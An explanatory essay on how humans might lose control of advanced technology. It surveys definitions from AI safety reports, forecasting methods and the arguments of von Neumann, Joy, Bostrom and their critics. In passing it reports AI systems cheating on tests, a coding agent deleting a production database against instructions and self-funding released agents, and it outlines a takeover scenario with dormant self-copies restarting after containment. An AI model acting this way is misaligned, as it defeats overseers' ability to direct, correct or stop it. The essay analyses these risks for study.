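# Loss of human control over advanced technology: the long-range warnings, the forecasts behind them and how to judge them

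## What the warning says and what losing control means

Loss of human control over advanced technology means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop something they have built, and have no clear way to regain that ability. Scientists and engineers have warned for more than seventy years that this could happen. The basic warning is that several powerful technologies are advancing at once, faster than people can learn to govern them, so control may be lost permanently. Artificial intelligence (AI) gets most of the attention now, but biotechnology (the engineering of living things) and nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the molecular scale) raise the same concern. One reason is that all three could produce self-replicating technology, which makes copies of itself, such as an engineered organism, a computer worm or a (still hypothetical) nanomachine.

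The warning is older than the computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day hold supremacy over people. In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann asked in a magazine essay whether humanity could survive technologies whose effects reached beyond the nations that owned them. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and animals), warned that people may be too slow to intervene once a fast machine is pursuing the wrong purpose. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would be the last invention people need make, provided it stayed docile. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as one danger because their products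 could copy themselves. In 2023 large numbers of AI researchers took up the warning. That year, according to Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) in *AI going rogue?*, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training, and the Center for AI Safety gathered signatures for a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports credible fears among scientists that some AI systems may soon behave like an invasive species in cyberspace.

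### Control, and what counts as losing it

Control over a technology is people's ability to direct what it does, correct it when it goes wrong, and stop it. These abilities can fail separately, as when a driver's steering jams but the brakes still work. In the sense that makes the warning alarming, losing control means that people no longer have this ability and nobody can see how to get it back. Car engineers also call a skid a loss of control, but the driver may regain control within seconds.

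Writers on AI disagree about both halves of this. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission released the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code says the risk comes from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Apollo Research. This definition covers the first half well but does not address permanence. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control, defined this way, is already happening. When an AI system cheats on a test to get a high score, its user has arguably failed to direct it. Outside the laboratory, a coding system wiped an entire production database after being told explicitly to make no changes.

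Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) drew up the original Singapore Consensus with more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries. It defines loss of control more strictly. Advanced AI systems, "such as AGI", must come to operate outside human control with "no clear path to regaining control". Its glossary explains AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. The wiped database doesn't meet this definition, because the people involved regained control easily. The consensus counts both people who passively cede control and AI systems that actively undermine it. In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann keep the core of the definition but drop the mention of AGI, so a large number of fairly modest systems could now qualify. They also describe two further routes, in which people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems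 or AI might slowly gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives another definition of loss of control, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition used the "no clear path" phrase, and Stix and colleagues pointed out that it did not settle whether a situation counts if people could recover control, but only at enormous expense. The new wording includes such situations. The 2026 report covers a narrower range of causes than the Singapore text. A footnote excludes "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes, and leaves that topic to a separate chapter on human autonomy.

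People can interpret the same definition differently. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the 2026 report's definition word for word and then lists overdependence on AI among the cases the definition covers.

Stix and colleagues found the same inconsistency across the wider literature. Some writers consider only AI more intelligent than humans, while others include any "sufficiently capable" machine. Some write about losing control and others about losing oversight, which is different because a person can watch a process without being able to change it. A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced has the broadest definition, which includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

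Their own remedy is a scale with three levels. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four official definitions, and judged only 12 of those concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They used that damage as a stand-in for severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt). The lowest level, Deviation, covers events that cause less than about $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government risk assessment. The next is Bounded loss of control, which people can contain, though possibly at great cost. The highest is Strict loss of control, which is permanent, and their example is human extinction.

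The scale is useful for everyday failures, which it places between "fine" and "catastrophe". It is less useful for the most severe outcomes. Stix and colleagues used a single dollar estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph cannot show a disaster that is terrible but brief, or a slow decline that never ends. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. The scale therefore has no clear place for an outcome in which humanity survives but permanently loses control, which is a good part of what the warning is about.

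Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, have a more basic complaint: people define the loss without first defining the control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals would not come about anyway. (Nobody controls the sunrise.) Drawing on cybernetics and control theory, they derive four requirements:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and to change them later.
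- There must be a working control loop, which senses the surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then starts again.
- The system needs "requisite variety", meaning enough capacity and enough different responses to cope with whatever disturbances turn up.
- The parts of the system must have goals that fit those of the whole.

Chin and colleagues give the example of a court that wants to decide cases on true evidence but receives a flood of AI-generated fake exhibits. Staff can check only so many documents in a day, and past that point the court lacks the variety to cope. It has lost some control, even though no machine has gained any. Chin and colleagues conclude that partial losses like this don't require anything close to superintelligence, and that the potential for them has existed for a long time. They also insist on asking who has lost control and at what level. When Air Canada's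 chatbot gave out discounts against company policy, for example, the airline lost control of its chatbot but not of its aircraft.

Some theorists deny that anybody ever controls a political system from outside, in which case there is little control to lose. Chin and colleagues answer that steering indirectly, through constraints and incentives, is an imperfect but meaningful form of control. That seems right, and it suits the subject, because most government of technology works that way. But their approach is broad enough to count a bakery's bankruptcy as a loss of control. They show clearly where control fails but say little about when a failure becomes permanent, so the condition that there is no clear way back still has to come from elsewhere.

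The wiped database makes a convenient test case for all of these.

| Definition | Must recovery be very hard? | Does slow dependence count? | Does the wiped database count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, as Stix and colleagues quote it | No | Unclear | Arguably yes |
| Singapore Consensus 2025, Tegmark and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Singapore Consensus 2026, Casper and Mindermann | Yes | Yes | No |
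| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | No | No |
| Three-degree scale, Stix and colleagues | Only at the upper degrees | Out of scope | Yes, at the lowest degree |
| Setting and achieving goals, Chin and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, as a partial loss |

### Misuse, accident, gradual loss and takeover

Public warnings often run four different things together, and they call for different remedies.

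Misuse is harm that a person does while in control of the technology. When someone uses an AI tool to turn a child's photograph into a sexual image, the harm is grave, but there is no loss of control because the tool is doing what its user wants. Casper and Mindermann cite UNICEF's finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed such abuse within a year. An accident is harm that nobody intended, from a technology that people can still correct or switch off. The wiped database is a fair example.

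Gradual loss of control happens as people depend more on technology and delegate more to it, without a single moment of takeover. In a clinical study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI support had dropped by 6% three months after their clinic introduced it. That loss of skill is a small part of the process, and a hospital can reverse it with training. The worry is that the same thing could happen everywhere for decades until, in Gruetzemacher's description, people have lost survival skills and control over infrastructure, or cannot agree to shut the systems off.

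In an AI takeover, AI systems, rather than people, come to decide what happens in the world. Such a takeover is hypothetical, and according to the 2026 report, current systems fall short of the abilities it would require. Gruetzemacher suggests it might involve a system that people had apparently contained, but that had left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and could restart once the emergency measures ended.

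He separates the cases because they call for different responses. For what he calls accidental loss of control, he proposes circuit breakers, automatic cut-outs like the trading halts on a stock exchange, because the trouble stops once something breaks the connection. A hostile system would adapt to each countermeasure, so for that case he proposes measures that escalate in planned steps. But he also classes overdependence as accidental, and there a circuit breaker looks doubtful, because shutting off a system does little to help people who can no longer manage without it.

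One kind of event can also turn into another. Someone who releases an engineered pathogen controls it before the release but has very little control afterwards. Casper and Mindermann see something similar in deliberately released AI agents, a few of which already earn cryptocurrency to keep themselves running. The person who launches such an agent has full control at first but may not be able to recall it.

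### Forecasts, warnings and how to score them

Critics object that most of this cannot be tested. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects) and found many bold claims with little support. They argue that such futures cannot be proven or disproven, and that readers can only judge how plausible they are. They searched the literature in September 2024, so their review does not cover the experiments of the past two years. Their complaint is still fair for many warnings, partly because of how people phrase them, and forecasting researchers have terms for these problems of phrasing.

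A long-range forecast is a statement about what will happen ten or more years ahead. A warning is a conditional forecast of harm, made so that people will act to prevent it. Warnings are hard to judge because, if people act and the harm never comes, the outcome alone cannot show whether the warning was right and effective or wrong from the start.

Resolution means deciding, by a rule fixed beforehand, whether a forecast came true. Suppose someone asks whether an AI loss of control will happen by 2030. A forecaster using the EU Code's definition could reasonably answer 99%, and one using the 2026 international report's definition could answer 2%, even if they agree about every future event.

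The base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. If a volcano has erupted in 4 of the last 100 years, a forecaster starts at about 4% for next year and adjusts from there. With new technology, the hard part is choosing the comparison, because all new technologies, self-replicating ones and past predictions of disaster would each give a different rate. There is also no direct count to start from, because humanity as a whole has never permanently lost control of anything.

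Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

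The Brier score rewards calibration and also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the mean squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster stated and what happened, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, p each stated probability and o the outcome. Lower is better. Take three forecasts of 90%, 60% and 10%, of which the first two events happen and the third does not. The squared gaps are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. They add up to 0.18, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.06. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

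Forecasters who exaggerate can expect a worse score under this rule, where lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.25 if they report 90%.

The score is much less useful for rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 10% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, even though one forecaster thought the event ten times as likely as the other did. The difference between them is far smaller than the 0.16 that the 60% forecast scored above. Only a long run of similar questions could show which forecaster was better, and no such run exists for a permanent loss of control.

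## The argument from fast change on many fronts

One form of the warning concerns the pace and number of new technologies more than any single one of them. Its defenders rarely write the reasoning out in full, but put together from several of them it has five premises:

1. New technologies now affect the whole earth, so there is no room left outside to absorb the strain they cause.
2. Useful and dangerous technologies are so entangled that people cannot stop only the dangerous ones.
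3. Some of the newest technologies can copy themselves, and building them takes knowledge more than rare materials, so a small group or a single accident could do enormous harm.
4. Institutions learn to govern a technology more slowly than it spreads.
5. Every new technology carries some chance of ruin, and the total chance grows as technologies multiply.

If all five premises are true, people will sooner or later lose control of something and be unable to regain it. But some premises are stronger than others, and the people who supplied them disagreed about what to do.

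### A finite earth

The first two premises come from von Neumann's 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, which he wrote for *Fortune* magazine while he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that societies had coped with the industrial revolution for well over a century because it had room to spread.

He argues that industry kept producing cheaper energy, better automatic controls and faster communications, each of which made the others more effective. Human reaction times and habits set the length of most activities, so people mostly used the extra speed to do larger things in the same time rather than to finish the same work sooner. A trading firm that acquired steamships and a telegraph line, for example, kept the same hours and began trading with another continent. This expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created as long as there was more territory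 to draw in and political units could grow to match, but the size of the earth puts an end to it.

Von Neumann took his main evidence from war. By 1940, he argued, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a serious defeat, and only Russia had enough space. He expected that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He also pointed to the climate, since burning coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. He thought people could soon change the climate deliberately for roughly what it had cost to build the railways. They could, for example, spread thin layers of coloured matter over ice fields. Such measures in one temperate region could upset the weather a quarter of the way around the globe.

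This premise is the best supported of the five. Carbon dioxide, nuclear fallout and new diseases all cross borders, and nobody can move out of their way. But von Neumann's safety factor had two parts, territory and political integration, and only territory has a fixed limit. He called the world "undersized and underorganized", and people can organize it better. So societies need new ways to absorb the strain, but the earth's fixed size doesn't prove that they will fail to find them. Von Neumann seems to have agreed. He offered no cure except a long series of small, correct decisions, and he thought the most hopeful sign was that humanity had come through similar tests before.

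### Whether people can ban the dangerous technologies

An obvious response is to ban the worst technologies and keep the rest. Von Neumann rejected this for several reasons:

- The sciences depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would stop a given line of work.
- Useful and harmful techniques sit side by side. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps half a decade at a time.
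- A country that broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so somebody would have to enforce the ban worldwide. An authority able to do that could exist only if the world had already solved its political problems.
- The industrial age is committed to invention, and he thought people would give it up only after the disasters they feared had happened.

The third reason is the strongest, and later events partly support it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, then ran a large secret weapons programme for much of the next two decades. Other agreements have worked better. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer, without giving up refrigeration. Governments have had most success banning a particular product or use while leaving the underlying science alone, which von Neumann's argument about the unity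 of science doesn't rule out.

He also set a very high standard by requiring that any separation of useful from harmful technology last. He accepted that a gain of even a few years could matter for military secrets, but a few years can also matter for harmful technology if a vaccine or a detection system arrives in the meantime. So the second premise holds against permanent bans on whole fields of knowledge, but is much weaker against delays and narrow prohibitions.

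### Joy's four steps

Joy (2000) updated the argument in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article in the magazine *Wired*. He had spent his career building the kind of technology he worried about. His case has four steps.

Joy begins with self-replication, which in his view sets genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics apart from earlier weapons, because a replicating machine or organism can make many copies of itself while a bomb explodes only once. He had worked on computer networks, where runaway copying was already familiar. He considered it a nuisance there, since at worst it disabled a network, but runaway copying in the physical world could do far more damage.

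Building nuclear weapons requires closely guarded information and either plutonium or enriched uranium, which are very hard to obtain. Joy thought the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so anyone with the necessary knowledge could use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

Government laboratories developed most of the weapons of the twentieth century, but competing companies were developing the new technologies for profit. Joy observed that there is no profit in publicising the dangers. A commercial industry is also harder to inspect than a weapons programme, because the same equipment serves commercial and military purposes and firms want to protect their secrets.

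Finally, the danger builds up through small advances that are each sensible. Someone improves a crop, someone else cures a disease, and the accumulated knowledge could also be used to make a plague. The last step of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, was large and difficult, and everyone involved could see it coming. Joy feared that the last step to uncontrolled replication might be small and sudden, leaving no obvious point to stop.

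These steps support two different conclusions, and Joy moves between them without saying so. One is that people may misuse the technology. He fears the empowerment of "extreme individuals", and his standard example is the grieving molecular biologist in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, who releases a disease on purpose. The other is that the technology may escape everyone's control. His example is "gray goo", a mass of runaway nanomachines that destroys the living world, possibly after a laboratory accident. In one sentence he says that genetic engineering gives people the power to create a plague "militarily, accidentally, or in a deliberate terrorist act", as though these were versions of one problem.

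The distinction between misuse and accident matters for prevention. Background checks on laboratory staff may stop a murderer, but they do little about an honest employee who makes a mistake. Engineers can design an organism to die outside the laboratory, which helps with accidents, but someone who wants a plague will leave that feature out. Of the steps in the argument, cheap materials matter most for misuse, because they let more people use the technology, while self-replication matters more for accidents, because it makes them so hard to reverse. Joy has a partial excuse for treating the two dangers together, because a contagious weapon involves both.

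Self-replication exists in biology and computing but remains hypothetical for nanomachines. Joy's claim that knowledge alone is enough was an exaggeration. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it tried to make biological weapons and never produced one that worked well. It still lacked practical skill, which people learn by working in a lab rather than by reading a manual. The need for that skill could disappear, but Joy wrote as though it already had.

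Joy's remedy was relinquishment, giving up certain technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. This is very close to what von Neumann had called impossible. Joy's best precedent was the US decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The Americans reasoned that such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so developing them would eventually arm the country's enemies. The precedent is good because it rests on self-interest, but it is narrow because the weapons had no commercial value. Joy himself expected it to be much harder to give up technologies that people want to buy.

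### Why institutions run late

Von Neumann asked whether people could adjust quickly enough, and Joy feared that time was running short, though neither thought failure was certain. The American sociologist William Ogburn had already named this kind of delay "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). People adopt new machines and materials first, and the laws, customs and habits that must fit them change later. One of his examples was the factory accident. Dangerous machinery spread through American industry in the late nineteenth century, but injured workers still had to sue under rules that judges had developed for small workshops. American states began to pass effective compensation laws only around 1910.

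Lawyers have a similar idea, the pacing problem, which is that law falls behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on it. Legislatures are slow, and their statutes tend to describe the technology of the day. In 1986 the US Congress gave weaker protection to e-mails that had been in storage for more than 180 days, because storage was expensive and anyone who left a message on a server that long had presumably abandoned it. Within twenty years people were keeping their e-mail indefinitely. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the police needed a warrant for it despite the statute.

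Faster change makes this worse even if institutions don't get any slower. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an important new technology arrives every two years and each takes twenty years to bring under reasonable rules. At any moment, ten technologies still lack such rules, because the backlog is the rate of arrival multiplied by the delay. If a new technology arrives every year instead, the backlog grows to twenty, even though legislatures work as fast as before.

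However, a lag leads to a permanent loss of control only if something irreversible happens during it, or if the technology becomes impossible to change while people wait. Many workers suffered before the compensation laws came, but most industrial injuries since then have happened under better rules.

The British scholar David Collingridge dealt with the second possibility in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). In what is known as the Collingridge dilemma, people can easily change a technology early in its life, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the car as an example. In the early 1900s, a British royal commission thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. Its members could not have foreseen suburbs that people can hardly live in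 without a car, and once those suburbs existed, giving up cars would have been expensive.

Careful study doesn't always help with the early half of the dilemma. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated that the bomb would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, give or take 2 million. It released the energy of 15 million tons. They had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing, but it contributed more than the other. Fallout poisoned nearby islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

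Collingridge recommended that people choose technologies they can correct later, and did not conclude that control is impossible. Such technologies are cheap to change, have faults that show up quickly, and are not the only option. This advice is sound for power stations but much harder to follow with a self-replicating technology, because a released organism can be beyond correction within weeks, long before society has come to depend on it.

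### The urn

In 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gave the argument its most precise form. He compared invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn a great many balls and none of them has been black so far. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things. (The general idea is older, and an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, finds an early version in Bertrand Russell's 1945 speech to the House of Lords about the atomic bomb.)

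Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

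He describes four ways in which this could happen:

- **Easy nukes.** Suppose anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some glass and a piece of metal. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to destroy a city and impossible to deter. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.
- **Safe first strike.** A technology gives a few powerful states a strong reason to attack first. Bostrom sees a related danger in a race to build machine superintelligence, where a developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead.
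- **Worse global warming.** Very large numbers of people each gain a little from something slightly harmful, and the total damage is catastrophic.
- **Surprising strangelets.** Responsible people go ahead with something that looks safe, such as a physics experiment, and it destroys the planet because of a hidden flaw in their calculations.

Joy treated misuse and loss of control as one danger, but these cases show the difference. The "easy nukes" case is misuse on a vast scale, since each bomber has full control of the bomb. In the warming case, humanity loses control of the climate even though each driver controls their own car.

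Some simple arithmetic shows how the risk might add up. Suppose each new technology has a chance p of causing ruin, and that what happens with one has no effect on the others. The chance that a single technology does no such harm is 1 − p. The chance that all n of them do none is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the total risk is

Total risk = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 50, the chance of getting through safely is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.605, so the total risk is about 39.5%. With 200 technologies it would be about 87%. However small p is, the total risk approaches 100% if people keep drawing forever. This is the mathematical basis for the claim that disaster must come sooner or later.

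But the formula assumes that the draws are independent, and one technology often changes the danger of the next. Vaccines, for example, change how much harm a new virus can do. Bostrom made a similar point about his own model, suggesting that we imagine elastic bands linking some of the balls and textures that hint at the balls' colours. People could then choose to reach for protective technologies before dangerous ones, a policy he calls differential technological development.

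To allow for such links, p can differ for each technology, depending on what came before. The chance of getting through is then (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ). The invented cases below all start at a risk of 1% and run for fifty technologies.

| What happens along the way | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 39.5% |
| After the 10th technology, a defence halves all later risks | 26% |
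| The same defence arrives only after the 30th | 33% |
| People learn, so each risk is 5% smaller than the one before | 17% |
| Each technology makes the next one 5% more dangerous | 88% |

A reduction of "5%" here means 5% of the previous risk, so 1% becomes 0.95%, then about 0.9%. If people keep learning at that rate, the total risk levels off at about 18%, however many technologies follow. In the last row, links between technologies raise the risk instead, as could happen if cheap computing makes it easier to design pathogens.

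The urn model does not show that ruin is inevitable, because the outcome depends on whether the risk per technology is rising or falling, which the model does not specify. Nobody has measured p, but the historical record sets a loose limit on it. If humanity had drawn 300 major technologies, each with an independent 1% chance of devastation, its chance of escaping devastation every time would have been only about 5%, which suggests that the average risk has been below 1%. Two things weaken this inference. Humanity could only ever look back on a record without extinction, however high the risk had been, and engineered viruses may have little in common with ploughs and steam engines.

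Bostrom writes that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care or wisdom. But luck was involved only if there were black balls within reach. He is more careful about the hypothesis itself, which he regards as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. That position is about right, given how little anyone knows about the contents of the urn.

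### Brown and Duguid on the missing brakes

The best-known reply to Joy came from John Seely Brown, a former director of the Xerox PARC research laboratory, and the historian Paul Duguid. In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) accepted that the dangers were real but objected that Joy had predicted the future by looking at technology in isolation. They called this tunnel vision, because technology and society shape each other, and someone who watches only the technology will miss the social forces that restrain it.

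In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that uranium would soon heat people's houses and power their cars, and dismissed the unsolved problems as "difficulties of detail". In 1974 experts were still predicting about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Costs, politics, protest and the interests of coal and gas producers, which a forecast based on physics leaves out, all helped keep the number down.

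Genetically modified food, a more recent case, looked unstoppable to supporters and opponents alike in the late 1990s. Within a few years, European regulators had put up barriers, protesters in India had attacked seed companies, and farmers were uprooting crops they feared nobody would buy. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the maize was found where it wasn't permitted.

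This evidence refutes the idea that technology follows a fixed course, but it is less reassuring about the dangers that worried Joy. Shoppers could refuse modified food because companies had to sell it to them, but a secret weapons laboratory doesn't depend on customers. Nuclear power stalled partly because it was expensive, whereas Joy was concerned with technologies that would be cheap. The restraints also didn't work everywhere, since by the time Joy wrote, the United States had already approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release.

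Brown and Duguid also answered the point about self-replication. A replicator, they argued, needs food, energy and suitable surroundings, and artificial replicators are so fragile that they work only under carefully controlled conditions. People can often change the surroundings by washing their hands, building sewers, tracing contacts and disconnecting infected computers. The cure for a computer virus spreads through the same networks as the virus. A biological virus that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading.

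This answer is strong for nanomachines, because their designers would have to provide almost everything the machines need, and a machine tough enough to live in the wild would be far harder to build than one that copies itself on a laboratory bench. The answer is much weaker for engineered organisms, because pathogens can live in human bodies, which people cannot shut down. Brown and Duguid themselves mention an invasive seaweed, possibly a mutant from aquariums, that was spreading along the coast of France. Even a disease that eventually runs out of hosts can kill a great many people first if it spreads for weeks before symptoms appear.

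The reply's argument about robots has weakened since it was written. Brown and Duguid relied partly on machines' social and linguistic limits, and wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the language skills of a five-year-old. People now hold long conversations with AI systems every day. This removes one reason for thinking Joy wrong about robots, though it doesn't prove him right. It also shows that sceptics can have tunnel vision, projecting a technology's present difficulties into the future just as enthusiasts project its growth.

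Brown and Duguid also challenged the fourth premise. In a footnote they criticised the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart for saying that technology was erupting while society fell behind. They argued that this assumes technology develops according to its own logic, when society has been shaping it from the start. They pointed out that Americans responded to the upheavals of the late nineteenth century with a burst of new institutions, from antitrust law to the Red Cross. Nuclear technology also led to new national and international bodies.

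The objection to Engelbart has some merit, but a particular law can still be out of date, whatever one thinks about technology in general. The historical examples support both sides. They show that societies do catch up, but that much of the catching up happened after the damage. American cities went through years of overcrowding and disease before the reforms, and the first nuclear institutions came after Hiroshima.

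Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerated predictions can do harm. Thomas Malthus argued at the end of the eighteenth century that population would outrun food. By his reasoning, after two hundred years there would be 256 times as many people but only nine times as much food. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. Meanwhile, in their account, his argument provided a justification for the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They feared that talk of extinction could make civil liberties look like a luxury.

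Bostrom's paper shows what they had in mind. He considers a "High-tech Panopticon" to protect the world against something like easy nukes. Everybody would wear a device with cameras and microphones that streams to the authorities at all times. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. He acknowledges the danger of tyranny and doesn't claim that the system would be desirable overall. Still, a permanent dictatorship with such tools would be a loss of control for nearly everyone who lived under it, so the calculation of risk should include the dangers of the surveillance as well as the dangers it is meant to prevent.

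### What is left of the argument

Joy's image of a world with no brakes is wrong, and so is the idea that enough inventions must eventually bring disaster. People choose which technologies to fund, buy, delay and forbid, and those choices change the odds. But Brown and Duguid say little about two conditions that almost all their examples depend on. Society had time to notice a problem and react to it, and it survived its mistakes. For example, people could make factories safer after a terrible accident because the rest of the country was unharmed and could pass laws.

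That kind of learning isn't available when the first serious failure spreads by itself and cannot be reversed. The argument is strongest for technologies that can fail this way, and engineered pathogens are the clearest example because biology already provides everything they need to spread. It is weakest for products that companies sell openly, that fail visibly and that people can withdraw. For technologies in between, how fast a failure can spread and how fast people can detect and contain it matter more than the number of other inventions. Institutions can respond late if containment is faster than spread. Otherwise they have to act before they know exactly what the harm will be, and nobody has solved that half of Collingridge's dilemma.

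Brown and Duguid thought warnings were still needed despite their reply to Joy. They hoped that people would listen to him and that he would turn out to be wrong as a result.

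## The argument from machines that make the decisions

People could also lose control of machines that never spread, and there are two main accounts of how. In the first, delegation, people hand decisions to machines because the machines decide better, and gradually lose control as the whole system becomes too complex for people to run and too necessary to switch off. In the second, divergent goals, a capable machine pursues a goal its makers did not intend and resists correction, because correction would stop it from achieving that goal. The result would be an AI takeover. The two arguments rest on different premises, so a good objection to one may not apply to the other.

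### Dependence before computers

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul described something like delegation before machines were capable of making decisions. *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954, is about "technique", his word for any method that people adopt because it is the most efficient. It includes accounting, advertising and police work as well as machinery. Ellul argued that once people can calculate which method works best, they hardly choose any more. A firm that keeps a slower method loses business to faster competitors, and an army that refuses a better weapon loses battles. He concluded that technique had become autonomous and developed by its own logic, whatever people wanted.

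That goes too far, as the stalled nuclear plants and rejected crops in Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy show. Efficiency also depends on what people decide to count. A factory that pours waste into a river looks efficient only if nobody counts the damage. But Ellul was right about the pressure of competition, and later versions of the argument rely on it.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner was more careful in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their aims to suit the means they have. A school might buy tests that a machine can mark and then start teaching what the tests measure. Nobody directs the whole system, though everyone still operates their own part of it. Winner suggested temporarily disconnecting some systems to find out how much people had come to depend on them.

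The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum to explain why such systems are hard to redirect. Society shapes a young system fairly easily, but a large, old one has expensive plant, as well as trained staff and investors who need it to continue. In a 1969 article Hughes traced this in the German chemical industry. BASF had built up engineers and high-pressure equipment to make ammonia, which Germany needed for explosives during the First World War. After the war it looked for other uses for them, and made methanol and then petrol from coal. This petrol was too expensive to compete with ordinary petrol, so the firm, by then part of IG Farben, needed state support and signed a contract with the Nazi government in December 1933. Momentum is weaker than Ellul's autonomy, because a war, a depression or a determined government can still change a system's direction, although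 the change is slow and expensive.

### The passage that Joy quoted

Joy's article includes a long passage about machine decisions by Theodore Kaczynski, the American mathematician known as the Unabomber. Joy first read the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Between 1978 and 1995 Kaczynski killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he posted or planted. One of the injured was the computer scientist David Gelernter, whom Joy knew. Kaczynski's crimes are not evidence for or against his argument.

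The passage describes two cases that could follow if computers come to do everything better than people. In the first, people let the machines decide without oversight. They can lose control without deliberately surrendering power or any machine seizing it, because they accept one machine decision after another for the better results. Eventually the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else's work, so everyone else depends on the elite's goodwill.

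Kaczynski's reasoning about dependence is partly sound, but he doesn't show that people who accept better decisions from machines will end up accepting all of them. A driver can follow a navigation system's route without letting it choose the destination. He also treats "the machines" as one system, when people could use some of them to check others. The case of the elite is a different danger, in which most people lose control to other people. His remedy, the destruction of industrial society, doesn't follow, because billions of people already depend on that society and, by his own reasoning, switching it off would be suicidal too.

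### Gradual disempowerment

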